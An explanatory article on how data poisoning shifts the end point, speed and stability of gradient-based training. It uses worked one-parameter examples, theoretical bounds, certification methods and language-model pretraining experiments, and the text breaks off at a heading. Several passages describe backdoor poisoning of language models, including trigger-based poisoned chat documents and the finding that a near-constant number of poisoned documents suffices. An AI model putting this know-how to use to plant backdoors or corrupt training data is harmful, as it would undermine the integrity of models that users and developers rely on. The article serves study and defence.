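# How data poisoning changes the convergence and dynamics of model training

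## Gradient-based training and what a poisoned example changes

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. An attacker may insert new examples, edit existing ones or mislabel them, and the model then learns from these alongside the ordinary examples. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. Few cases are documented outside the laboratory, because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases NIST lists are Google's Gmail spam filter, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016. All three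 systems kept learning from new data after their release.

Researchers often judge a poisoning attack by the errors of the finished model. Poisoned data also affects where the parameters converge during training, how many steps that takes, and sometimes whether they converge at all.

### How gradient-based training works

A trainable model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large neural network has billions of them, and θ stands for the whole list. A loss function scores the model on one example, with a higher number for a worse answer. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, distinguish the expected risk, which is the average loss over all the examples the model might encounter, from the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. Nobody can compute the expected risk, so training minimises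 the empirical risk instead. Poisoning exploits this by changing the training examples, which changes the empirical risk.

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, over and over:

θ ← θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every step takes a lot of computation, much of it redundant when many examples are similar. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore uses a small random batch of examples for each step. One pass through the dataset is called an epoch. A single batch can give a step in the wrong direction, but over many random draws the batch gradient averages to the full gradient, so the parameters tend to move toward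 lower loss.

SGD typically makes fast progress early and then slows sharply. Bottou and colleagues explain why with a case in which each example has its own best value of θ, spread over some interval. When θ is far outside the interval, every example gives a step in the same direction, but once θ is inside it, the steps conflict and progress becomes slow and erratic. On a bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent on the full dataset shrinks the remaining error by at least a constant factor per step, while SGD with suitably shrinking steps reduces it only in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The best θ for a poisoned example may lie far from the best values for the other examples.

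*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) lists Adam among the most common optimisers in deep learning. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. The step is η times the average gradient divided by the square root of the average squared gradient. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, the factor of a hundred cancels and the step stays at roughly η, whereas an SGD step would grow a hundredfold.

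But poison adds an occasional large gradient rather than enlarging every gradient equally. Under Kingma and Ba's default settings for Adam, a lone gradient after a long run of zeros produces a step of about 3.2η, whatever the gradient's size. Adam thus limits the jump from a single bad example, but its average of squared gradients stays high for roughly a thousand steps afterward, which shortens those steps and slows learning.

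### The clean and poisoned parts of the gradient

Let ε, the poison rate, be the fraction of training examples that an attacker has altered. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the training loss as a weighted sum of the loss on clean data and the loss on poison. The gradient splits the same way:

expected gradient = (1 − ε) × clean gradient + ε × poisoned gradient

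With SGD this holds on average, but not in every batch. At ε = 1%, a batch of 100 examples contains one poisoned example on average, and about 37% of batches contain none.

A poisoned example can affect training only through the size and direction of its gradient. When 1% of the examples are poisoned (ε = 1%), poisoned gradients 99 times as long as the clean ones contribute as much to the sum as the clean gradients do. If they point in the opposite direction, they cancel the clean gradient and progress stops. If they point at right angles to it, the clean part of the step is unchanged, but the parameters also move in a direction in which the clean data would not have moved them.

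In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean examples in each epoch of training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They measured the ratio of the gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions). In one experiment, they added 100 pictures of a dress with a coat overlaid, all labelled "dress", to 10,800 clean pictures of dresses and coats. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones throughout training, and the cosine was below zero. The gap in length was larger when they added the same 100 pictures while retraining a network that had already learned the clean data, because its clean gradients were already small.

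The pattern was different when 1% of the pictures had a white square added in the corner and were labelled "coat". The poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones in the early epochs, but by the end of retraining both the length ratio and the cosine had fallen towards zero. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that the network learned the square as an extra feature that conflicted little with the old ones. The measurements come from small models on one easy dataset, but they show a difference between poison that keeps contradicting the clean data and poison that a model can fit, after which it adds little to the gradient. Some defences clip gradients above a set length because poisoned gradients can be so large.

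Training converges where the gradients from the clean and poisoned examples cancel. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses this balance to define which parameter values an attacker can reach. The clean gradient is usually not zero at such a point, so changing the parameters could still lower the clean loss, but training no longer changes them. The training loss has flattened, so the run has converged by any test that uses only that loss, but this alone does not show whether the loss on clean data is low.

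How fast a poisoned run converges and whether it stays stable depend on curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard result for a loss that is an exact parabola with curvature a. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. If ηa is close to 0, the distance shrinks slowly. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. Above 2, each step lands further away and the parameter diverges, so the largest stable learning rate is 2/a. With many parameters, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) has one curvature for each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the same rule applies to each direction separately. The clean and poisoned data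 contribute to the Hessian with weights 1 − ε and ε, the same weights they have in the gradient.

### Kinds of poisoning and what the attacker controls

An availability attack aims to make the whole model perform badly, or to stop it from training. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà et al., 2022) also includes attacks that slow the model's answers without changing its error rate. A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to the poisoned examples, and the model later misbehaves on any input that contains it. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker needs some control over the inputs at test time as well as over the training data.

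The clean loss is the right measure of harm only for availability attacks, which NIST says are usually detectable by monitoring ordinary accuracy metrics. A successful backdoor can leave the clean loss almost unchanged, so the right measure for backdoors is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended.

Attackers also differ in what they can change, and when. In the most common setting, the attacker fixes the poison before training starts and cannot adjust it later. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker also cannot choose the labels, because someone else assigns them. The victim may train a new model from scratch on the poisoned data or fine-tune an existing one, and the retraining experiment of Hong and colleagues shows why this choice affects the balance of gradients.

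Other attackers act while data arrives. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies a model that takes one gradient step for each new example. The semi-online attacker knows the whole stream of clean data in advance, may insert a limited number of examples anywhere in it, and cares only about the final model. The fully online attacker knows only the examples that have already arrived, can insert examples only at certain steps, and tries to keep the loss on clean examples high throughout the run.

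An attacker who fixes the data before training also fixes the poisoned gradient as a function of θ. An attacker who can respond at every step chooses the poisoned gradient's value each time, based on the current θ. Other attackers control only the order of the examples, which leaves both parts of the gradient formula unchanged but removes the random sampling that SGD relies on.

In a gradient attack, a participant in shared training submits a gradient directly instead of supplying poisoned data. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) compares the two attacks under matched conditions. Data poisoning was less effective overall, because there may be no data point that produces the gradient the attacker wants. It could still cause the worst outcomes, including availability attacks on neural networks.

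### A model with one parameter

Even an attacker who must set the contents of 1% of the data before training, and so has the least freedom to react, can change the end point, speed and stability of a run. A model with one parameter can illustrate this. The model predicts y = θx, and every clean example has x = 1 and y = 1. The loss of one example is ½(θx − y)², its gradient is (θx − y)x, and its curvature is x². On clean data the average gradient is θ − 1, so training ends at θ = 1. The curvature is 1, so training is stable for learning rates below 2. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the distance to the end point halves at every step.

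Now let 1% of the examples have x = 1 and y = −9. This is a wrong label on an ordinary input. The average gradient becomes

0.99(θ − 1) + 0.01(θ + 9) = θ − 0.9

and training ends at 0.9. The label does not appear in the curvature, so the speed and the largest stable learning rate are exactly what they were. Somebody watching the run would see a smooth approach to a minimum.

SGD with one example per batch fluctuates more than descent on full-dataset gradients. On clean data, every example has a zero gradient at θ = 1, so the parameter settles there. With the wrong labels present and η = 0.5, θ spends most of its time near 1 until a poisoned example moves it to about −4. Each clean example that follows then halves its distance from 1. The value 0.9 is the average over these swings, and θ may be far from it at any given step.

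Suppose instead that the poisoned 1% has x = 20 and y = 0. The label is unremarkable and the input is large. The gradient of such an example is 400θ, so the average is

0.99(θ − 1) + 0.01(400θ) = 4.99θ − 0.99

and training ends at about 0.2. The curvature has risen from 1 to 4.99, which brings the largest stable learning rate down from 2 to about 0.4. The setting η = 0.5, perfectly good on clean data, now multiplies the error by about −1.5 at every step. A run that starts at θ = 0 goes to 0.50, −0.25 and 0.86, and after ten steps it has reached about −11.

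| | Clean data | 1% at x = 1, y = −9 | 1% at x = 20, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End point | 1 | 0.9 | 0.198 |
| Curvature | 1 | 1 | 4.99 |
| Largest stable η | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Training loss at the end point | 0 | 0.495 | 0.397 |
| Clean loss at the end point | 0 | 0.005 | 0.321 |

The two loss rows show that training loss is a poor measure of the damage from poisoning. Of the two poisoned runs, the one with large inputs has the lower training loss but about 64 times the clean loss of the other. Higher curvature also doesn't always slow training. At η = 0.2, the run with large inputs lands almost exactly on its bad end point after one step, while the clean run still has 80% of its distance to go.

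Small batches make the stability limit on η much lower. If a batch consists of just one of the large inputs, the step multiplies θ by 1 − 400η, which is −159 at η = 0.4. With batches of one example, the average squared error stays bounded only if η is below about 0.006.

The choice of optimiser also changes the largest stable η. Cohen and colleagues give formulas for gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. With that fraction at 0.9, the standard (Polyak) form raises the largest stable η in the example from 0.40 to 0.76, so training at η = 0.5 would converge. Nesterov's variant lowers it to 0.27. Adam's bounded step size rules out exponential growth, but the gradient is still zero at the same point, so a full-dataset run that settles will settle at 0.2.

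Lowering the learning rate fixes the instability in a one-parameter model, but with several parameters it also slows learning in directions the poison barely affects. Suppose a second parameter has clean curvature 1 and the poisoned examples have zero input for it, so the poison barely affects this direction. On clean data with η = 0.5, the second parameter's error falls below 1% of its starting value in 7 steps. After the attack, the whole model needs a smaller η, and at η = 0.3 the second parameter takes 14 steps. If the poisoned inputs are at x = 200, however, the curvature in the first direction is about 401, so η must stay below 0.005 and the second parameter needs more than 900 steps.

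Neural networks follow this arithmetic only in part, because their curvature changes as they train. Cohen and colleagues found that during full-batch gradient descent, a network's largest curvature tends to rise on its own until it reaches 2/η. The parameters then oscillate and the loss spikes, much as in the parabola, but training does not diverge. The curvature stays at or just above the limit, and the loss keeps falling over longer periods. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained image classifiers with ten optimisers, all of them SGD or variants with some form of momentum, and found that the choice of optimiser mattered only near this limit. At lower learning rates, the curves almost coincided after correcting for each optimiser's overall step size. Poison that raises a network's curvature may therefore cause loss spikes or push the parameters towards flatter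 regions, whereas the one-parameter model would diverge.

Large inputs are also easy to exclude. A filter that rejected anything above x = 1 would remove the point at x = 20 but keep the mislabeled point at x = 1. Backdoor triggers are usually small patches within the normal range of pixel values, and they can have little effect on curvature. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that when a backdoor was added to logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on handwritten digits, the largest curvature with respect to the weights rose only marginally. The curvature with respect to the input pixels rose far more, but it does not determine the stable learning rate.

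## Where training ends when a fixed share of the data is poisoned

If the poison rate is small, a short calculation predicts how far poison moves the end point of training for any model with a smooth loss. In the one-parameter model, the prediction is exact for the poison with wrong labels but far off for the poison with large inputs.

### How far the minimum moves

Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the clean loss, so that the clean gradient at θ₀ is zero. Once a share ε of the data is poisoned, the average gradient at θ₀ is εg, where g is the average poisoned gradient minus the average clean gradient, both taken at θ₀. Training therefore moves away from θ₀. After a small move δ, the clean gradient has grown from zero to about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the clean loss. The parameters settle where the two contributions cancel:

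Hδ + εg ≈ 0, so δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

This leaves out the curvature of the poisoned data. In the gradient, that curvature is multiplied by both ε and δ, and δ is proportional to ε, so the omitted term is of order ε².

Near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance, which gives the damage:

excess risk ≈ ½ δᵀHδ ≈ ½ ε² gᵀH⁻¹g

Doubling the poison rate doubles the shift and quadruples the excess risk. Halder and colleagues prove both formulas in a slightly more general form, in which the evaluation loss may have a different Hessian, G, from the training loss. The matrix in the middle then becomes H⁻¹GH⁻¹.

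Because of the factor H⁻¹, poison does the most damage in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat. Suppose g has a component of 1 in each of two directions, one with clean curvature 1 and the other with clean curvature 0.01. The parameters move by ε along the steep direction and by 100ε along the flat one, and the flat direction contributes 100 times as much excess risk.

In the one-parameter model, θ₀ = 1 and H = 1. A mislabelled example has a gradient of 10 at θ₀, so the formula predicts a shift of −0.1 and an excess loss of 0.005. Mislabelled examples have the same curvature as the clean ones, so the omitted term is zero and both predictions are exact. An example with x = 20 and y = 0 has a gradient of 400, so the formula predicts a shift of −4 and an excess loss of 8. The actual shift is about −0.8, and the actual excess loss is about 0.32.

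When every loss is exactly quadratic, it is easy to keep the omitted term. With H_Q for the Hessian of the poisoned data, the shift is

δ = −ε[(1 − ε)H + εH_Q]⁻¹g

For the large inputs, the bracketed term is 4.99 instead of 1, which cuts the shift from 4 to 0.8. These examples have a large gradient at θ₀, but the gradient shrinks fast as θ approaches 0, the value that fits them. Adding more of them cannot move the end point past 0, so the excess loss cannot exceed 0.5.

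| Poison rate (x = 20, y = 0) | Predicted shift | Actual shift | Predicted excess loss | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.04 | −0.038 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | −0.4 | −0.29 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1% | −4 | −0.80 | 8 | 0.32 |
| 10% | −40 | −0.98 | 800 | 0.48 |

The poisoned share ε counts as small when it is small compared with the ratio of clean to poisoned curvature, which here is 1/400, or 0.25%. Below that rate the quadratic law roughly holds. Raising ε from 0.01% to 0.02% multiplies the damage by 3.7, while raising it from 1% to 2% multiplies the damage by only 1.2.

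*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* analyzes a regression model on random data without the small-ε approximation. An attacker contaminates up to half of the examples in one class with an added pattern. The model has an explicit solution in the limit where the numbers of examples and inputs grow together. The fitted weights align with the direction of the pattern, and the paper derives the distribution of the model's output on new examples that contain it.

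### What the quadratic law assumes

Halder and colleagues assume that the clean and poisoned losses are analytic near θ₀, meaning they equal their Taylor series there. Two continuous derivatives would be enough for the leading terms above, but analyticity also rules out fractional powers of ε anywhere in the expansion. The result can be quite different when the loss has a kink. If the one-parameter model used the absolute error |θ − y| on inputs of x = 1, its best θ would be the median label, and 1% of wrong labels would not move it. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, also have kinks.

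The clean optimum must also be nondegenerate, meaning that H has positive curvature in every direction. Otherwise, H⁻¹ does not exist. Suppose the model gets a second input that is 0 in every clean example and 1 in every mislabelled one. The clean loss is then flat in the second parameter. At any poison rate above zero, the best fit has θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −10, which fits both the clean examples and the wrong labels perfectly. The excess clean loss is zero, and the shift no longer depends on ε, which affects only how long training takes. Large networks often have many flat or nearly flat directions, so this is a serious restriction.

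A third condition is that the poison stays the same as its share changes. An attacker who can choose any label can offset a lower poison rate with a more extreme label. At ε = 0.1%, a label of −99 produces the same shift of −0.1 as a label of −9 did at 1%. If labels must stay within a fixed range, the attacker soon reaches the most extreme label allowed and can't offset further reductions in the rate.

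The law also describes a stationary point, and many training runs stop before reaching one. If the clean gradient is still nonzero when training stops, a parameter shift proportional to ε changes the clean loss by an amount proportional to ε. In the example with mislabelled data, with η = 0.5 and a start at θ = 0, the clean loss after one step on the full dataset is 0.026 higher with 1% poison than without poison, and 0.055 higher with 2%, which is nearly linear. At the end of training, the increases are 0.005 and 0.02. The linear term can also be negative. From a start at θ = 2, the poisoned run has the lower clean loss after one step because the poison shifts θ in a direction that lowers the clean loss.

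A linear term also appears when the best parameters for the clean training set are not the best for held-out clean data, as usually happens with finite data. Halder and colleagues include both effects in their account of language models. The damage they measured in these models fits a non-integer power of ε.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem is local. It guarantees exactly one stationary point near θ₀ for small enough ε and describes how that point moves. A network trained from scratch has many minima, and poisoning could lead training towards a different one.

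### Bounds that hold for any poison within a budget

*Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) bounds the clean loss of SGD without assuming a nondegenerate minimum or a fixed kind of poison. The attacker sees the whole clean sample and has unlimited computing power, but does not know the random choices SGD will make. The attacker faces a limit on the size of the change to any one input, on the sum S of the changes to all n inputs, or on the share of labels flipped.

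They start with convex losses, which have no separate local minima to get stuck in. For a linear model with bounded weights and inputs and a smooth loss, moving an input by some distance changes its gradient by at most a constant times that distance. Training on poisoned data is therefore the same as training with an error ζₜ in the gradient at each step t. If the weights stay within a ball of radius D, the clean stochastic gradients have a root-mean-square length of at most G, and no error is longer than B, then T steps of SGD with a suitable learning rate give

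expected excess loss ≤ 5D(G + B)/(2√T) + (2D/T) × (sum of the lengths of all ζₜ)

The bound applies to the average of the parameters over the run. Its first term is the usual rate for SGD on convex problems, with a somewhat larger constant. The second term arises because the excess loss of a convex function at any point is at most the gradient's length times the distance to the optimum. Two points in the ball are at most 2D apart, so an error ζₜ can add at most 2D times its length to the bound on the excess loss at that step. Averaging over T steps gives the formula.

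If the errors add up to no more than a multiple of √T, both terms shrink like 1/√T and SGD keeps its ordinary convergence rate. But this requires the poison rate to fall as the dataset grows. If each poisoned example causes an error of about the same size, this limit might allow 100 poisoned examples out of 10,000 but only 1,000 out of a million, a drop from 1% to 0.1%. At a fixed poison rate, the errors add up in proportion to T, and the bound levels off at a floor proportional to ε.

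For some convex losses, the floor is linear in ε, which is worse than the quadratic law. Wang, Mianjy and Arora prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. For example, suppose the clean loss is either εw or −εw, for w between −1 and 1. An attacker who adds an error of length ε to each gradient can make every gradient zero in both cases. The learner then cannot tell which end of the interval is the minimum, so any w it picks has an excess loss of at least ε in one of the two cases. The quadratic law does not apply because these losses have no curvature.

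In experiments with linear models trained on 500 to 60,000 handwritten digits, the excess loss fell with more data and rose with more corruption. The curves changed shape when the corruption parameter reached about 250, which is close to the square root of 60,000, the point where the theorem's bound stops being informative.

### Why very wide networks fare worse

Wang, Mianjy and Arora extend the result to networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. They train only the hidden layer's weights and assume that every input has length 1 and that a wide network's gradients at its random starting point separate the two classes by a margin γ. The table gives their conditions and results for d-dimensional inputs, omitting constants and logarithms.

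| | Few large input changes | Many small input changes | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one input | γ/√d | 1/√(md) | none |
| Total budget | S up to γ²√n | S may grow in proportion to n | ε up to about 1/√n |
| Smallest width m | 1/γ⁸ | 1/γ⁸ | 1/γ⁸ |
| Largest width m | n/(γ⁴S²) | set by the limit on each change | set by the limit on ε |
| Average clean error during training | 1/(γ²√n) | 1/(γ²n) | 1/(γ²√n) |

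The proof works because the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients. The convex argument then carries over, except that an input change of length ‖δ‖ can alter the loss by up to about √(md)‖δ‖, which grows with the square root of the width.

Input changes with a total length of S can add about √m × S/n to the average loss, ignoring any dependence on dimension. Keeping this increase below the clean rate of 1/(γ²√n) sets the upper limit on width: m must be less than n/(γ⁴S²).

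If an attacker changes each input by a small enough amount, the poisoned loss on an example is always at least a constant fraction of its clean loss. SGD therefore cannot drive down the poisoned loss without also driving down the clean loss, so the clean error still falls quickly even if the attacker alters the entire dataset. For flipped labels, the proof uses the fact that flipping a label adds exactly the network's signed output to the logistic loss. This term is harmless when multiplied by a small enough ε.

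The numbers in these guarantees are far from practical, so the theorems are more useful for showing which quantities matter. With a margin of 0.1, the smallest permitted width is about 100 million units before constants. For 60,000 examples, the total budget for large changes is about 2.4 times the length of a single input. Even the "large" changes are modest, since 1/√d is about 0.036 for a 28 × 28 pixel digit image.

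The experiments support the role of width. Wang, Mianjy and Arora trained convolutional networks, with widths from 10 to 100,000, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On clean data, accuracy rose steadily with width. Under each of the three attacks, it rose, levelled off and then fell as width increased. In a poster, they conclude that extremely over-parameterised networks are more susceptible to attack. The paper's theorems support a weaker claim, because they give sufficient conditions for SGD to succeed, and SGD may still succeed when those conditions are not met. Wang, Mianjy and Arora leave open whether SGD must fail on very wide networks, and whether depth has the same effect as width.

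### Why stable training can still give a high clean loss

Algorithmic stability is the usual tool for showing that a trained model will do as well on new data as on its training data. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any test example by at most a small amount. That amount also bounds the expected generalisation gap, the loss on new examples from the training distribution minus the training loss.

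For ordinary SGD on a smooth convex loss, the standard stability bound is of order ηL²T/n, where η is the step size, L is the largest possible gradient length, T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples. If L covers the poisoned examples too, the bound is the same with or without poison. But the training distribution now includes the poison, so stability guarantees only that the model does about as well on new data poisoned in the same way as it did on its training data. It doesn't guarantee that the model does well on clean data.

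For a small poison rate the two are related. Losses are not negative, so the clean part alone cannot exceed the total:

clean loss ≤ (loss on the poisoned distribution)/(1 − ε)

A stable algorithm that reaches a low training loss on data with 1% poison must therefore also have a low clean loss. Stability alone does not guarantee a low clean loss, because it limits the gap and not the training loss. In the one-parameter model, the gap is practically zero for a large sample, but the large inputs keep both the training loss and the clean loss high. If the attacker alters every example, ε = 1 and the inequality gives no information.

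Attacks that add faint noise to images often alter every example. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, study such attacks on adversarial training, a defence that replaces each training input with the most damaging version within a small distance of it. Their stability bound for this method changes when the data are poisoned, because it includes the variance of the gradients, the initial loss and, for non-convex losses, the curvature at the starting point. They point out that two earlier bounds stay the same.

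One study tested five kinds of poisoning noise on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, and poisoned the test set as well to measure the generalisation gap on the poisoned distribution. The effective attacks narrowed the gap and lowered the model's accuracy under adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-100, increasing the strength of one attack also reduced both the gap and the accuracy. A small generalisation gap can therefore be a symptom of successful poisoning, because the noise is easy to learn and the model fits new noisy images as well as the ones it was trained on.

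Defences can also make stability itself worse. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) considers n participants who train a model together, each with m examples, of whom f have poisoned data. The system combines their gradients with a robust averaging rule designed to limit the influence of outliers. The paper proves that in the worst case, replacing one example can change the loss by an amount of order

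ηC²T × [f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)]

where C limits the length of the gradients. With ten participants, two of them poisoned, and 1,000 examples each, the left-hand fraction is 0.25 and the other is 0.000125. More data per participant shrinks only the latter. This is a worst-case result about a particular averaging rule, but it means that the reassuring bound for plain SGD does not carry over to every robust variant. The same paper finds that gradient attacks harm generalisation even more than data poisoning does.

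### Following every possible training run

The results so far limit the damage for broad classes of problems. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compute limits on how far poisoning could move the parameters for one particular dataset, network and training schedule. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval for each parameter that provably contains the parameter's value under any permitted attack.

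All the intervals start with zero width at the initial parameters. At each step, the method calculates the lowest and highest gradient that each example could have for any parameters inside the current intervals. It makes the same calculation with the example altered in the worst permitted way. If the attacker may alter k examples per batch, then for each parameter the method picks the k examples whose alteration raises the gradient most, and separately the k that lower it most. This gives a smallest and a largest possible average gradient. The update is

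lower end ← lower end − η × (largest gradient)

upper end ← upper end − η × (smallest gradient)

After the last step, a similar calculation gives the range of outputs the network could produce for a test input. If the correct class has the highest score throughout that range, no permitted attack can change the prediction. When the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the method must also clip each example's gradient, because otherwise a single example could move the parameters any distance.

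The intervals are safe but often much too wide, as the one-parameter model shows. If the attacker can set the labels of 1% of the examples anywhere between −9 and 1, with η = 0.5 and a start at θ = 0, then θ lies between 0.45 and 0.5 after one step, and the method gives exactly that range. After two steps the true range is 0.675 to 0.75, but the method gives 0.65 to 0.775. It computes the upper end by combining the highest θ with a gradient calculated at the lowest θ, although no single run has both. After ten steps the true range is about 0.1 wide, and the computed interval is 5.7 wide. Real gradient descent brings nearby runs closer together on a bowl-shaped loss, but the computed intervals never get narrower, because the largest gradient is always at least as big as the smallest.

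The intervals are even looser when there are many parameters, because the method assumes the worst examples for every parameter at once, which no actual attack could achieve. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues compared the intervals with real attacks on a network that predicts household electricity use. They altered the inputs of 2,000 examples per batch to push chosen parameters in various directions. The attacked runs stayed close to the clean run, well inside the computed intervals. Stronger attacks might move the parameters further, but the one-parameter calculation shows that much of the intervals' width can be artificial.

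The intervals widen with larger networks and higher learning rates, and they narrow with larger batches because a fixed number of altered examples has less weight in them. Useful guarantees often require bigger batches or fewer epochs than usual. In one test the researchers fine-tuned the last layers of a classifier on retinal scans, with 3,000 scans of a newly added disease in each batch of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 of those 3,000 labels were open to attack. The added computing time was moderate in most experiments. A step took 0.25 seconds instead of 0.12 on the electricity data and 53 instead of 42 on driving videos, but training on the retinal scans took almost ten times as long as normal.

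The intervals also hold against an attacker who chooses new poison at every step. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies robustness to such attackers using the long-run distribution of the parameters.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove the looseness altogether. They write the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker alters each example. Each parameter value is a single variable wherever it is used, so the calculation can no longer pair the highest θ with a gradient computed at the lowest θ. Every solution the solver finds is a working attack, and as it searches it also lowers a limit that no attack can exceed. When the strongest attack found reaches that limit,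 the worst case is known exactly. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid guarantee.

Exactness limits the method to small problems. The experiments use only linear models, with 80 to 320 training examples and an hour of computing for each problem. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Each result also applies to only one starting point and one order of the examples. Still, the exact method gave useful answers on these problems, while interval methods, which need less computation, could guarantee an accuracy of only 0%.

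It also showed an optimal attack on a linear regression on diabetes data, where the attacker could change 50 of the 320 labels by up to 0.5 and tried to keep the training loss high throughout the run. The best attack made the loss oscillate, presumably because the altered labels in successive batches pulled the parameters in different directions. A learning rate above the stability limit is presumably not the cause, since labels do not affect the curvature of the loss in linear regression.

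## How damage grows with the poison rate and with training time

The quadratic law predicts that a tenfold cut in the poison rate reduces the excess clean loss a hundredfold. When Halder and colleagues pretrained language models, the damage still grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed during training.

### Pretraining matched clean and poisoned models

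Halder and colleagues trained language models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, using an architecture like that of the open OLMo models. They inserted poisoned documents at random positions among the clean ones. Each poisoned document imitates a chat in which the user's message contains a trigger, an unusual character repeated ten times. The assistant replies with random characters in one version and in French in the other. The poison rate ε is a share of tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads.

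The researchers measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not whether the trigger worked, and used higher poison rates than backdoor studies usually do. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a working trigger requires a near-constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the training data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
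|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion | 64 |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion | 33 |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion | 28 |
| 774 million | 16.5 billion | 21 |
| 1.29 billion | 39.9 billion | 31 |

The budget listed for the largest model is twice what the paper's own formula gives. If the listed figure is right, comparisons between this model and the smaller ones mix the effect of size with the effect of longer training.

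All the runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 1. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, token budget and learning-rate schedule. The researchers evaluated the models on held-out clean text every 500 steps.

Their measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The damage Δ is the relative rise in perplexity:

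Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model)/(perplexity of the clean model) − 1

When Δ is small, it almost equals the increase in clean loss. At a given point in training, the results roughly fit

Δ ≈ Cε^a

Doubling the poison rate doubles the damage when a = 1, multiplies it by 2.8 when a = 1.5, and multiplies it by 4 when a = 2.

Both a and C drift during training. In all the models, a starts near 1, then falls in the smaller models and rises in the larger ones. By the end of the planned token budget, both are higher in larger models.

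C is the damage the formula would give at ε = 100%, so a higher C does not necessarily mean more damage at realistic poison rates. For example, a = 1 with C = 2 and a = 1.5 with C = 20 both give a 2% rise in perplexity at ε = 1%. The model with the larger C has a smaller rise at ε = 0.1% (0.06% against 0.2%) but a larger one at ε = 10% (63% against 20%).

### Why a non-integer exponent is surprising

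Under the assumptions behind the quadratic law, damage can depend only on whole powers of the poison rate ε. Early stopping or a mismatch between training and held-out data adds a linear term, which is still a whole power. As ε shrinks, the lowest power present dominates, so the exponent must approach a whole number. Halder and colleagues call this the analyticity barrier. If an exponent of 1.3 persisted down to arbitrarily small poison rates, one of the assumptions must have failed.

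Over a limited range of poison rates, however, a smooth model can imitate a fractional exponent. In the one-parameter model with poisoned inputs at x = 20, the exponent between two nearby poison rates is

2/(1 + 399ε)

The exponent in that model is 1.9 at ε = 0.01%, 1.0 at 0.25% and 0.4 at 1%. The loss is smooth, and the exponent falls only because the damage saturates. A sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a fractional power, with an exponent that climbs from 1 to 2 as ε grows. The language-model fits alone therefore don't show that the barrier has been broken, and Halder and colleagues call for further experiments at small ε.

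### Heavy tails and a cutoff that depends on ε

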